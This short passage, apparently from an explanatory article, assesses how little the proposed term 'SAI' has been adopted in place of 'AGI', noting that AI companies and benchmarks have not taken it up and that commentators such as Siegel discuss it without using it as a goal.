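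There is little sign that anyone outside the authors' circle has adopted SAI. No major AI company has publicly replaced AGI with SAI, and no established benchmark reports a score for it. Siegel and New Savanna discuss the term approvingly, but neither uses it as a goal for their own work, and Siegel heard of the paper from one of its authors, Philippe Wyder. Some researchers may be using the term without attracting attention, and nine months is a short time for a new term to spread.
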